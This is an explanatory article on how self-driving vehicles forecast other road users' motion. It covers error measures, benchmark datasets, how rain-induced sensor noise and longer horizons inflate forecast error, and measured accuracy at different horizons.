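# Trajectory prediction for self-driving vehicles in bad weather and at long horizons

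## How self-driving systems predict the motion of others

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, estimates where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next several seconds. A self-driving vehicle needs these forecasts because its own manoeuvres take time. Before it crosses a junction, for example, it has to compare the space it will occupy in four seconds with the space others may occupy by then. The model that makes the forecast is called the predictor, and the prediction horizon is how many seconds ahead it forecasts. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks trained on recorded traffic now dominate the field's benchmarks. These networks lose accuracy when rain, fog, snow or sensor noise degrades their input. They also lose accuracy when they forecast further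 ahead, because small errors about speed and intention grow with time.

### From the sensors to the plan

Suppose a self-driving car is about to turn left at a junction in the rain. An oncoming car is approaching in a lane marked for going straight or turning left. The two paths will cross if its driver goes straight, but not if its driver turns left. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) uses a lane like this to explain why a single past can lead to several futures.

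Prediction starts with raw sensor data. Cameras supply images. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a 3D cloud of points, each recording how strongly the surface reflected the light. Radar gives a coarser picture but measures speed more accurately (Shi, Chen and colleagues, *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). Rain can blur the camera images and reduce the number of LiDAR points.

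Next, detection software searches the data from one instant for road users and fits a box around each, with a position, a size, a heading and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Tracking then links each road user's boxes over time into a track, which is the vehicle's record of that road user's past positions, headings and speeds. At our wet junction, the oncoming car's track may have a box half a metre from the true position, or no box for several instants. The tracker may even lose the car and start a new track without the car's earlier history.

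The predictor uses the track to generate several possible paths and gives each a weight, perhaps 0.6 for straight on, 0.3 for a left turn and 0.1 for slowing down in lane. The planner uses these paths to rule out any course for the self-driving car that could end in a collision. If most of the weight is on "straight on", the self-driving car should wait. Because cars usually slow before they turn, the predictor may shift weight to the left turn if faulty boxes make the oncoming car appear to be braking. The planner may then accept a gap that does not exist.

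### What goes into a predictor and what comes out

Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, write the task compactly. Let $X^t$ be the joint state of all road users at time step $t$, with $t=0$ as the present. The predictor $M_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its trained parameters, receives the last $H$ states and returns an estimate of the next $T$:

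$$\hat{Y} = M_\theta(X), \qquad X = (X^{-H+1},\dots,X^{0}), \qquad \hat{Y}\approx(Y^{1},\dots,Y^{T}).$$

Most current predictors also receive a map that represents lanes and crossings as chains of short line segments and includes the traffic rules that apply to each. The tracks of surrounding road users matter as much as the track of the road user being predicted, because a driver's next move often depends on who else is at the junction. For each road user, the predictor usually returns six possible paths, each with a confidence score.

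*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor with the two-part design typical of the field. An encoder converts every track and map element into a list of numbers, then updates each list using the others, so that the list for an oncoming car also includes information about its lane and the cars around it. A decoder uses these lists to produce a new list for each possible future, which small networks convert into a series of positions and a confidence score.

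Predictors are hard to train because each recording shows only one future, even when an oncoming car could have either turned left or gone straight. The usual remedy is winner-take-all training, in which the predictor proposes several paths and the training procedure strongly corrects only the one closest to what happened. This keeps the other paths from collapsing into an average of "left" and "straight", a path that would hit the kerb. Zhou and colleagues explain that predictors trained this way often return near-copies of one path and cannot rank them sensibly. In their decoder, each path depends on those before it. Training rewards the earliest path that matches the recorded future and pushes the later ones towards other manoeuvres. A version of the design won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting interacting road users.

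Another approach trains a predictor without making its possible paths compete. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) train a predictor called DONUT-NLL to assign high probability to the recorded future, taking all its possible paths together. A separate procedure then picks six paths from that probability distribution. DONUT-NLL achieved the best results on Waymo's motion benchmark. It also revealed a weakness in how the field evaluates predictions, which is explained with the error measures below.

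### Modular systems and end-to-end models

The junction example assumed a modular system, with separate stages for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Most developers have worked this way since the DARPA Grand Challenges, the robot-car races that the US defence research agency began in 2004. Engineers can test each stage alone and trace a failure to its source. But separating the stages loses information. Wang and colleagues point to the thresholds and filters between them. If a cyclist in heavy rain produces a detection just below the cut-off, the predictor receives nothing about the cyclist.

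An end-to-end model is one network trained to go from sensor data to a driving plan. In its purest form it makes no explicit forecasts, so it is hard to check whether a bad plan came from a bad forecast. Many research systems therefore keep the stages but train them together. UniAD passes information through detection, tracking, prediction and planning largely in sequence. PARA-Drive runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel from one shared overhead representation of the scene.

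Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, places its system between the two types. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into both recognisable objects and learned numerical summaries. A "World Decoder" uses them to predict what other road users will do and to generate the vehicle's own trajectories. Training signals pass through the whole model, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the vehicle follows it. Earlier that year, Abdel Madjid and colleagues had classed Waymo's system as modular, while Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* stressed the end-to-end training that Waymo now shares with Tesla. Both descriptions are partly right. The system still makes explicit forecasts, and a diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at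 Waymo*, shows "agent predictions" as an output next to "driving actions". Waymo's post gives no error figures for those forecasts, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how accurate they are in rain.

In bad weather, the design matters because it determines how sensor errors affect the prediction. In a strictly modular system, a predictor that receives only positions and speeds cannot distinguish a braking car from a badly measured one unless the tracker also passes on its uncertainty. A jointly trained model can in principle distinguish them using information retained from the sensor data, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

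### Measuring the error

The two basic measures are distances in metres between the forecast and the true positions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all time steps up to the horizon. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With $\hat{s}_t$ for the forecast position at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the true one,

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t-s_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat{s}_T-s_T\rVert .$$

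When a predictor returns several paths, researchers usually report minADE and minFDE, the errors of the best path in the set. They can identify the best path only after they know the true one.

The simplest baseline is the constant-velocity model, which assumes that a road user keeps its current speed and direction. It needs almost no computing power and ignores the map and other road users.

The following example shows how the measures work. The oncoming car starts at the origin, moving at 10 metres per second, then slows down and begins a left turn. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the distance travelled along the original lane, then the distance to the left, both in metres. The "straight on, steady speed" path is also the constant-velocity baseline's prediction.

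| Path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Confidence | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | (9, 0) | (16, 3) | (22, 6) | | | |
| Straight on, steady speed | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | (30, 0) | 0.6 | 5.3 m | 10 m |
| Straight on, slowing | (9, 0) | (16, 0) | (22, 0) | 0.1 | 3.0 m | 6 m |
| Left turn | (9, 0) | (16, 2) | (22, 5) | 0.3 | 0.7 m | 1 m |

For the steady-speed path, the distances at the three steps are 1, 5 and 10 metres, so its ADE is 16/3, or about 5.3 metres. The left-turn path is the best of the three and gives a minADE of 0.7 metres and a minFDE of 1 metre. These scores are excellent even though the predictor put 60 per cent of its confidence on a path that ended 10 metres from the true position. The planner must act before the turn happens, so it can judge the paths only by their confidences.

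The same gap appears in real results. *Argoverse 2* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, tested a predictor named WIMP on six-second forecasts for cars, buses and motorcycles. WIMP's FDE was 7.71 metres for a single predicted path and 2.90 metres for the best of six. Plain FDE and minFDE are therefore not comparable, even for the same model on the same data.

Definitions of minADE also vary slightly. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules page for its benchmark, uses the path with the lowest average error, whereas Wang and colleagues use the average error of the path with the most accurate endpoint. Both rules select the left turn in the junction example, but they can select different paths in other cases.

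Many benchmarks add a miss rate, the share of road users for whom no forecast ends close enough to the truth. Argoverse 2 allows 2 metres in any direction. Waymo uses a rectangle that grows with the road user's speed. Spreading the paths widely tends to lower the miss rate, while clustering them tightly around the most likely outcome tends to lower minFDE, so a predictor can trade one for the other. Knoche and colleagues measured this trade-off with DONUT-NLL. One rule for choosing the six paths gave a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a miss rate of 12.0 per cent. Another rule, applied to the same network, gave 1.33 metres and 9.0 per cent. A difference of 30 centimetres between two published predictors may therefore be weak evidence that one models traffic better than the other.

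The constant-velocity baseline did badly on Argoverse 2, with an ADE of 7.75 metres and an FDE of 17.44 metres. Much of this error arises because the dataset's makers searched their recordings for unusual and difficult motion. The baseline is harder to beat on ordinary stretches of road, where most cars keep their speed and lane. It is still a useful minimum standard, because if a learned predictor does worse on the same rain-damaged tracks, its training is hurting its accuracy there.

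### The main datasets

Much of the evidence on prediction comes from three public datasets, which differ in how much history a predictor receives and how far ahead it must predict. The figures come from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Observed | Forecast | Samples per second | Total recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 | 574 hours |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 | 763 hours |
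| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 2 | 5.5 hours |

Waymo's researchers recorded about 103,000 scenes of 20 seconds each and cut them into 1.1 million overlapping nine-second windows, according to *MotionLM* (2023). Waymo's benchmark covers up to eight road users per scene and scores each forecast at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Waymo ranks entries by their average score over those three times, which combines short and long horizons. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 separate scenarios from six US cities, and nuScenes has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore.

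The sampling rate matters when observations are missing. Two seconds of history sampled twice per second gives a predictor only four or five positions per road user, so losing two removes nearly half the track. Argoverse 2 provides about fifty positions, so losing two would remove only about 4%.

All three datasets contain cleaner tracks than a moving vehicle can produce for itself. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), human annotators drew the boxes in nuScenes, and several rounds of checks followed. The nuScenes mapping vehicles did not drive during or after rain. Waymo labelled its tracks with software that runs after the drive. The dataset's original paper, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), describes the result as "significantly higher fidelity than typical onboard 3D perception stacks". In Argoverse 2, the main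 road user in each scenario is visible from the first moment to the last. These choices make sense for comparing predictors, but they mean that a standard benchmark score measures how a predictor performs with nearly perfect tracks, which our car at the wet junction does not have.

### Robustness and the effects of weather

Such scores do not measure robustness, which Hagenus and colleagues define in two parts. First, a robust predictor should give consistent forecasts when its input changes slightly, so if $\tilde{X}$ is a lightly disturbed version of the tracks $X$, then $M_\theta(\tilde{X})$ should stay close to $M_\theta(X)$. Second, it should have learned relationships that hold beyond its training data, instead of memorising patterns peculiar to that data. A predictor that forecast the same path for everyone would pass the first test perfectly, so robustness results should be reported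 with accuracy figures.

The survey also separates natural robustness, which concerns disturbances that could arise in ordinary driving, from adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes that an attacker designs to do the most harm. Bad weather is a natural disturbance. Attacks can show how wrong a forecast can be in the worst case, but they are little help in estimating its error in typical bad weather.

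Prediction models must generalise despite distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Wang and colleagues distinguish shifts in the input from shifts in the relationship between input and outcome. Weather can cause both. It can change the input by making the track of a normally driven car noisy. It can also change the relationship, as when a driver brakes early because the road is icy. Better sensors would not help with this second kind of shift, which can occur even when the track is perfect.

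Weather can therefore cause a wrong forecast by three routes:

- It spoils the measurements, so that the predictor works from tracks with wrong positions, wrong speeds or missing observations.
- It changes how people drive, walk and cycle, so that an accurate track may lead to a different future than it would on a dry day.
- It is rare in training data, so that the predictor has had few examples from which to learn either effect.

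## Why errors grow with the horizon and with noisy input

If a tracker places an oncoming car half a metre too far forward, an otherwise correct forecast stays half a metre out at every horizon. An error in speed does more harm because it adds to the forecast's position error every second. Trackers often have to infer speed from a series of positions, so noise in those positions causes errors in speed, which make the forecast less accurate as the horizon grows.

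### From noisy positions to a wrong speed

Suppose a car drives straight at constant speed and a self-driving vehicle measures its position $n$ times, $d$ seconds apart. Each measurement has a random error with standard deviation $s$, independent of the others. A common way to estimate the speed is to fit a straight line by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps to the measured positions. The slope of the line is the estimated speed $\hat v$. A textbook result gives its variance:

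$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat v)=\frac{s^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}=\frac{12\,s^2}{n(n^2-1)\,d^2}.$$

The sum in the middle measures how widely the measurement times $t_i$ spread around their mean. When $n$ is large, halving the number of positions makes the variance about eight times larger, because there are fewer positions and they cover a shorter time.

The forecast extends the fitted line to a point $T$ seconds after the last measurement. The variance of that point is

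$$\frac{s^2}{n}+\left(T+\frac{(n-1)d}{2}\right)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat v).$$

The first term is the error in the car's average position. The second is the speed error multiplied by the time since the middle of the observation window, because an error in slope tilts the fitted line about its midpoint. After about a second, the speed term dominates, and the standard deviation of the forecast grows almost in proportion to $T$.

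The table applies the formula to tracks sampled ten times per second. Each error listed is a standard deviation along one axis, so if the actual errors follow a bell curve, about a third of them are larger than the listed value.

| Positions | Noise per position | Error in speed | Error 2 s ahead | Error 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (1 s of history) | 0.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.24 m | 0.8 m |
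| 11 (1 s of history) | 0.5 m | 0.48 m/s | 1.2 m | 4.1 m |
| 3 (0.2 s of history) | 0.1 m | 0.71 m/s | 1.5 m | 5.7 m |
| 3 (0.2 s of history) | 0.5 m | 3.5 m/s | 7.4 m | 29 m |

Noise adds less than a metre of error to a forecast, even at eight seconds, if the predictor has good measurements and a full second of history. With only three poor measurements, the forecast is useless at eight seconds and doubtful at two. A predictor has only about three positions for a car that has just come into view. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) labels a road user "late" if the vehicle detects it no more than 0.3 seconds before the forecast.

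The noise levels in the table are illustrative. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) estimated the noise in three public datasets by fitting smooth curves to many recorded tracks. For vehicles around the recording car, the part of the noise that did not depend on distance was about 0.16 metres in Argoverse 1 (the predecessor of Argoverse 2), 0.04 metres in Argoverse 2 and 0.02 metres in Waymo's data. Another part grew with distance from the sensors. In Argoverse 1, it rose from 0.13 metres at a range of 10 metres to 0.25 metres at 40 metres. Noise of 0.1 metres is therefore somewhat worse than in most tracks in current benchmarks, and 0.5 metres is far worse. These estimates do not measure how much noise rain adds.

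Real tracks also contain occasional large errors, which the formula does not cover. Suppose ten of the eleven positions are perfect and the last is 2 metres too far forward, perhaps because the tracker briefly attached another vehicle's box to the car. The fitted line then misses by about 8 metres eight seconds ahead. To find faulty tracks, Yao checked for a 2-metre gap between the observed and smoothed positions and for physically implausible acceleration. These checks removed 6.8 per cent of the vehicle tracks in Argoverse 1 but only 0.05 per cent of those in Waymo's data, not counting observations that Waymo had already marked as invalid.

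A longer history reduces the effect of noise. With fifty positions, as in Argoverse 2, noise of 0.5 metres causes an error of only about 0.5 metres at eight seconds. But this works only if the car kept a constant speed for all five seconds. If it was accelerating, the slope of the line is close to its speed in the middle of the window, not its current speed. For a steady acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, this lag adds about 2 metres to the eight-second error with a one-second window, and about 11 metres with a five-second window.

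Fitting a curve instead of a line would capture the acceleration, but it would also make the prediction much more sensitive to noise. With eleven positions and 0.1 metres of noise, the error this noise causes eight seconds ahead rises from 0.8 metres to about 25 metres, because the fit must estimate acceleration from very small differences between positions. When the history is short and noisy, a tracker that assumes constant speed therefore misses real braking, while one that estimates acceleration can mistake noise for braking.

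### Noise that persists from one moment to the next

The calculation so far assumes, as Yao does, that each position error is independent of the one before. This assumption is often wrong for boxes that detection software fits to sensor data. If spray hides the rear of a car, the software may place the box too far forward for as long as the spray lasts.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If the vehicle takes twice as many measurements in the same second, the variance of the speed estimate falls by about half. When errors persist for several measurements, the extra measurements largely repeat the same error. If each error carries over 70 per cent of the previous one and the overall noise level stays the same, the speed error from eleven positions is about 50 per cent larger, and the 4-metre error at eight seconds becomes about 6 metres.

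The effect depends on how the error changes during the window. A constant offset shifts every position equally and leaves the speed correct, but a slow drift is more harmful. If the box drifts forward by half a metre over one second as the spray clears, the estimated speed is half a metre per second too high, and the forecast is about 4 metres too far ahead at eight seconds. More frequent sampling would not help, because the new positions would follow the same drift. Researchers who add independent noise at each time step can therefore underestimate the harm from real detector errors, so some train with time-correlated noise instead.

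Extra sensors can help if their errors have a different cause. Radar measures the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, without comparing successive positions. An error of 0.1 metres per second in this speed would add 0.8 metres of error to a prediction eight seconds ahead, even when the box's estimated position is inaccurate. But radar doesn't measure sideways motion, so it gives little information about how fast a car is crossing the vehicle's path.

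### What prior knowledge can repair

A fitted line uses only the measurements, while a learned predictor can also use statistical patterns in how traffic moves to reject implausible speeds.

Suppose cars in a certain lane travel at 10 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Three position measurements of a new car, each with half a metre of noise, give an estimated speed of 17. That estimate has a standard error of 3.5 metres per second, so it is less reliable than the lane average. Bayesian estimation weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so the measurement gets about a quarter of the weight and the lane average three quarters. The combined estimate is about 11.7 metres per second. Its standard deviation is 1.7 metres per second instead of 3.5, which cuts the error in predicted position after eight seconds from about 29 metres to about 14. With eleven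 positions and 0.1 metres of noise, the measurement would get almost all the weight.

Yao applied the same principle to whole trajectories. The method first estimated from many recorded tracks how vehicles typically move and how noisy the measurements are. It then fitted each track as a compromise between its measured positions and the typical patterns. A neural network trained to minimise squared error on noisy tracks can learn a similar compromise without an explicit formula, because the prediction that minimises this error is the average of the futures that followed similar tracks, which already discounts improbable speeds.

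The map can play the same role. Yalamanchi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Prediction of Vehicle Behavior*, combined a neural network's forecast with the centre line of the lane. Their method stayed close to the forecast when the network's stated uncertainty was low, and moved towards the lane as that uncertainty grew. They tested it on 240 hours of driving in several US cities. The network alone had the smallest sideways error at short horizons, while following the lane did better at five and six seconds. The combination performed well at both. They gave every method the same speed profile, so the test shows that lanes limit sideways error but doesn't show whether they limit errors along the road. They also supplied the lane closest to the car's actual path, whereas a deployed predictor would have to infer the lane.

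Prior knowledge helps only if it fits the conditions. If rain slows traffic in the example lane from 10 to 8 metres per second, a predictor that still gives three quarters of the weight to the dry-weather average will overestimate the speed by 1.5 metres per second, which alone causes a 12-metre position error at eight seconds.

The predictor must also account for how noisy its input is. For positions with only 0.02 metres of noise, the best weight on the measured speed in the example is above 99 per cent, even with three positions. A network trained only on such clean tracks will probably learn that weight. When its input later has half a metre of noise, it will rely too heavily on the measured speed and make nearly the full 29-metre error. The same problem arises in the tracker. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts a road user's next state and then moves that estimate towards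 the new measurement. The size of the correction depends on the noise level that engineers set in the filter. If they set it for dry weather, the filter will follow faulty boxes in fog, but if they set it too high, the filter will react late when a car brakes.

### Acceleration, turning and choices at junctions

Even a perfect track does not record what the driver will do next. If a car begins to accelerate at a constant rate $a$ just after the forecast, a constant-speed forecast is wrong by

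$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,T^2.$$

If a prediction misses a gentle change in speed of 0.5 metres per second squared, the position error is 1 metre at two seconds and 16 metres at eight. The error grows sixteenfold over a fourfold longer horizon, whereas the position error caused by a fixed error in speed would grow only fourfold.

Errors in direction grow in much the same way. A fixed error in heading makes the sideways error grow in proportion to time, while an unforeseen turn makes it grow with the square of time. The table compares these effects for a car travelling at 10 metres per second.

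| Cause | Growth with horizon | Error at 2 s | Error at 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed wrong by 0.5 m/s | proportional to $T$ | 1 m | 4 m |
| Heading wrong by 2 degrees | proportional to $T$ | 0.7 m | 2.8 m |
| Unforeseen acceleration of 0.5 m/s² | proportional to $T^2$ | 1 m | 16 m |
| Unforeseen turn of 1 degree per second | proportional to $T^2$ | 0.35 m | 5.6 m |

The heading error would be three times larger at motorway speed, enough to move a forecast across two lanes. But where a tracker infers heading from positions, the per-axis calculation already includes this noise, so adding the two errors would count it twice.

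Drivers do not hold one acceleration for eight seconds, so the square law is only an approximation. If the acceleration drifts randomly, as in the motion model that Yao used to find faulty tracks, the position error grows faster, in proportion to the horizon raised to the power 2.5. Speed limits and the car ahead eventually stop this growth. Measurements from German motorways come close to the square law. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) report that their baseline predictor's root-mean-square error rises from 0.10 metres at one second to 2.16 metres at five, a factor of about 22, compared with 25 under a pure square law. The recordings came from drones and were very clean, so noisy input explains little of this growth.

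At junctions, error can also grow because the possible futures split into separate paths. At the junction in the first section, the oncoming car's two possible positions after three seconds were 10 metres apart, depending on whether it went straight or turned left. Suppose that 70 per cent of drivers with identical tracks go straight and 30 per cent turn. Always predicting "straight" is right most of the time, but 10 metres off for the rest. The forecast that minimises the average squared error lies between the two paths, where almost nobody drives, 3 metres from the straight-ahead position and 7 metres from the turning one. Its root-mean-square error is 4.6 metres, the lowest possible for any single forecast from the same information.

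A map reduces the number of likely paths but doesn't rule out the others, because drivers sometimes turn from the wrong lane, cross solid lines and run red lights. Abdel Madjid and colleagues argue that predictors must allow for such violations.

Noise hides the clues to a driver's intention. A car that is about to turn might brake at 2 metres per second squared. Fitting a curve to eleven positions with 0.1 metres of noise gives an estimate of acceleration with a standard error of about 0.7 metres per second squared, which is small enough to detect the braking. With half a metre of noise, the standard error is 3.4, which is too large. The predictor then has to rely on how often drivers turn at that junction, and if it guesses wrong, the resulting error can be much larger than the noise itself.

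### Error that no predictor could remove

Part of every forecast error comes from the model, and part from information that the model does not have. For squared error the division is exact. Let $X$ be everything that the predictor receives, $Y$ the true future position, $\hat y$ the forecast and $m(X)$ the average of all futures that can follow $X$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert Y-\hat y\rVert^2 \mid X\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert Y-m(X)\rVert^2 \mid X\big]+\lVert m(X)-\hat y\rVert^2 .$$

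The first term on the right is the irreducible error, also called aleatoric uncertainty. Even a perfect model would have this error, such as the 4.6 metres at the junction. The second term is the reducible error, which better training, more data or a better design could remove. Researchers use the related term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty caused by limited training.

Here, "irreducible" means that the uncertainty cannot be reduced with the given input. A turn signal could settle the choice at the junction, but only for a predictor that receives camera information. *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes, in a related field, that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is not absolute, since complete knowledge could in principle remove both. If rain has erased the braking from a track, a larger network cannot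 recover it from that track, but a better sensor might capture it.

Chugh and Dorn tried to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Their predictor forecasts a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turn, then calculates its positions from them with a simple motion model. They trained several copies of the predictor from different random initializations. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the copies disagreed, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread each copy predicted for its own forecasts. Aleatoric uncertainty made up a significant share of the total and grew faster than linearly with the horizon.

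Some of the error was reducible, since averaging the copies cut the five-second error from 2.16 to 1.87 metres. An earlier version of the predictor, which forecast positions directly without the motion model, had an error of 3.17 metres. These comparisons show the least error that could be removed from the weaker models, but not how much of the remaining 1.87 metres a better model could remove.

The aleatoric figure is also the networks' own estimate, and it may understate the spread at long horizons. Chugh and Dorn drew a random acceleration at every time step, independent of the last. Independent accelerations partly cancel over five seconds, whereas a real driver who starts to brake usually continues for a while. Across the test set, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was only about 0.33, so the predicted uncertainty was a weak guide to which individual forecasts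 would fail.

Noise in the recordings also limits how low a forecast's measured error can go, because researchers can only score forecasts against measured positions. That limit is low in current benchmarks. Yao found that smooth curves could reproduce eight-second vehicle tracks in Waymo's data with an average error of 3.7 centimetres along the road and 1.6 centimetres across it. The best predictors make much larger errors, so most of their error comes from mispredicting the motion.

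*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, suggests that much of the remaining error is reducible. The researchers trained predictors of many sizes on 447,000 hours of driving, using 5 seconds of history to forecast the next 11. The training loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the true future, kept falling as a power law as training compute increased, and distance errors fell too. For the same amount of training compute, the best forecasting model was about fifty times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suspect that driving models need more data to learn uncommon behaviour. If so, the reducible error should be especially large in rare weather.

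### Feedback in step-by-step decoding

The way some predictors generate a path adds further error. A step-by-step, or autoregressive, decoder forecasts the next short movement, adds it to the history and uses the result to forecast the movement after that. During training, the history usually contains the true positions, but in use it includes the decoder's own earlier output, a mismatch known as exposure bias. If that output has drifted towards the kerb, the decoder is continuing from a situation that was rare in its training data, and its next step is likely to be worse.

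Errors build up faster when the decoder cannot recover from a mistake. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025), which concerns video but draws on the general theory of imitation learning, states that errors grow linearly in expectation and quadratically in the worst case. Suppose an eight-second forecast has ten steps per second, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake. If the decoder recovers at once, an average of 0.8 of the 80 steps are bad. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the average is about 25. In this second case, the number of bad steps grows quadratically at first, because a longer forecast has both more chances for a mistake and more steps for each mistake to spoil.

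*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) measured a similar effect. Its model predicted the recording vehicle's path for the next six seconds, moved the vehicle along the first part of that path, and then predicted again from the new position. On nuScenes, the final error of a single predicted path was 7.17 metres when the model predicted only once and 7.18 metres when it predicted again every two seconds. When it predicted again every half second, the error rose to 8.37 metres, and the share of paths that left the road rose from 1.0 to 5.7 per cent.

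The remedy was to train the model on such drifted positions and teach it to return to the recorded path. With half-second updates, this cut the rate of leaving the road by 67 per cent and collisions by 22 per cent on nuScenes. On DeepScenario, a set of drone recordings of busy junctions, collisions fell by 35 per cent. The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths and could not react, so the collision rates are only a rough guide to real traffic.

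The result also applies more directly to the vehicle's own path than to forecasts of other road users. When a self-driving car predicts an oncoming car's path, it measures that car again a fraction of a second later, which interrupts the feedback. Within a single eight-second forecast, no new measurement corrects the errors, so a step-by-step decoder is vulnerable, particularly if a noisy track has given it a starting point unlike its training data.

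Developers can limit the problem in several ways. *Less is More*, a 2025 paper on a driving model that outputs one waypoint at a time, uses scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces true positions with the model's own output during training. In Waymo's scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues train the model on true histories, but its decoder chooses each movement from a fixed set. They suspect that this coarseness may hide small errors that would otherwise build up. A decoder that produces the whole path at once avoids this feedback, but its errors still grow because of wrong speeds, unforeseen acceleration and unknown intentions.

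### Why rain calls for longer forecasts

Rain can also increase the horizon that a vehicle needs, because a wet road makes braking slower. With an initial speed $v$, a reaction time $t_r$, a friction coefficient $\mu$ and gravitational acceleration $g$, the time to stop is

$$t_{\text{stop}}=t_r+\frac{v}{\mu g}.$$

The formula assumes a level road, a constant braking force and full use of the available grip. The example uses a speed of 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a reaction time of 1 second, and illustrative friction coefficients of 0.7 for a dry road and 0.4 for a wet one. Real coefficients vary with the tyres, road surface, water depth and speed.

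| Road | Friction | Time to stop | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 5.4 s | 96 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 8.6 s | 145 m |

The six-second horizon of Argoverse 2 and nuScenes covers the whole stop on the dry road, but even Waymo's eight-second horizon is slightly too short on the wet road. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, which is plausible for packed snow, stopping would take more than 16 seconds.

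A vehicle does not always need to predict as far ahead as its stopping time, because it often has to slow down only enough for someone else to clear its path. In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car at 30, 40 or 50 kilometres per hour. Over 6,600 runs, they gave the planner perfect forecasts of different lengths. A horizon of 1.6 seconds was enough to prevent every collision. Travel time was best with 7 to 8 seconds, and passenger comfort kept improving up to 15 seconds. They recommend 11.8 seconds as a general guideline for such crossings.

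The comfort result fits the stopping formula. The researchers counted braking as comfortable below 0.89 metres per second squared, and at that limit a car needs almost 16 seconds to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. But the simulation left out sensor noise and forecast errors, so it shows how far ahead a perfect forecast remains useful. A real forecast may already be too uncertain to help at a much shorter horizon.

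Rain therefore increases prediction error both by adding noise to the measured positions and by lengthening the required horizon. If it raises the noise in eleven positions from 0.1 to 0.5 metres and the horizon from 5.4 to 8.6 seconds, the error from noise grows from about 0.6 to 4.3 metres. The error from an unforeseen acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared grows from 7 metres to more than 18. Slowing down shortens the horizon. At about 17 metres per second (62 kilometres per hour), the car can stop on the wet road in 5.4 seconds, the same time it needs on the dry road at 108 kilometres per hour.

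## Measured accuracy from one second to ten

Benchmark recordings supply nearly perfect tracks, so they show how quickly prediction error grows with the horizon without the effect of bad weather. Errors from different datasets can't be compared directly, because each dataset selects road users differently and supplies a different amount of history, and some papers score the best of 25 predicted paths while others score the best of five. It is safer to compare one predictor's errors at different horizons on the same dataset.

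### Error at each horizon

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown by manoeuvre in *SAIL*. They trained their predictor, also called SAIL, with extra weight on rare and risky manoeuvres and tested it on nuScenes with two seconds of history. The table lists its minFDE in metres. The paper does not state how many predicted paths were used for these figures, but the model's settings specify 25.

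| Horizon | Normal driving | Abrupt acceleration | Abrupt braking | Sharp turn | Abrupt lane change | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 s | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 3 s | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 s | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 5 s | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 6 s | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.41 | 0.88 |

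Over all cases, the error rises about sevenfold as the horizon increases sixfold, from one second to six. Abrupt lane changes are the hardest manoeuvre to predict at every horizon. Their error exceeds that of normal driving by 0.14 metres at one second and by 0.63 metres at six.

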